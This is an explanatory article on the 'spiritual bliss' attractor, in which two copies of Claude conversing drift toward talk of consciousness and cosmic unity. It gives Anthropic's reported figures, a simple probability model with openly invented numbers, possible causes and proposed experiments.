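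By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, gratitude and spiritual language, sometimes in Sanskrit. Some ended in strings of emoji or near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor because conversations that began differently tended to end similarly. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 conversations of 30 turns each, about 96 times on average.

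The pattern was less common when the models had been given a task or role. In automated safety tests, where researchers assigned tasks or roles (some of them harmful), about 13% of the conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. The 90% to 100% figure therefore applies to a very unusual situation, and is a poor guide to how often Claude brings up cosmic unity when people ask for help with ordinary tasks such as spreadsheets.

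Anthropic reported that the behaviour had emerged without deliberate training, but did not establish its cause. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that Claude has a slight tendency toward spiritual talk, which grows as two copies respond to each other. Each reply gives the next a little more spiritual language to continue, and there is no human to change the subject, as there would be in an ordinary conversation.

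A simple model shows how a small tendency could have such a large effect. Let a be the chance that an ordinary conversation turns spiritual at any given turn, and b the chance that a spiritual one turns back. The probability that the conversation is spiritual after n turns is then

$$p_n = \frac{a}{a+b}\left[1 - (1-a-b)^n\right]$$

In the invented figures below, a is 5% whether the model talks with a person or with a copy of itself. A person brings the conversation back to another subject 30% of the time, while two copies of the model do so only 1% of the time.

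| Turns | Two copies of the model | The model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 38% | 14% |
| 30 | 70% | 14% |
| 50 | 80% | 14% |

The model starts with the same small tendency in both columns, which differ only because of how the other speaker responds. This fits Anthropic's observations reasonably well, including the lower rate when the models had a task to return to. It doesn't explain why the tendency is toward spirituality rather than another subject.

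This has several possible explanations. Training for warmth and agreement may lead both copies to exchange thanks and praise, and such an exchange may naturally end in the language of mystical unity. Another possibility is that two AI systems with no task are most likely to discuss what they are, as they do in much fiction, and that discussions of consciousness often borrow from Buddhism and other Eastern traditions. Or post-training may have given Claude a lasting interest in the subject. These explanations are compatible, and a transcript alone can't show how much each contributes.

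Pairing Claude with a different company's model would help separate the possible causes. If the conversations still became spiritual when the other model was blunt and rarely thanked anyone, mutual praise would be a less likely cause. Researchers could also start copies of Claude on a long exchange about gardening and see whether they still moved on to consciousness.

The transcripts contain little religious doctrine. According to the system card, the two copies almost never referred to supernatural beings. A model could therefore write at length about oneness and eternity to another copy of itself, then tell a user that it has no belief in God, without contradicting what it wrote.
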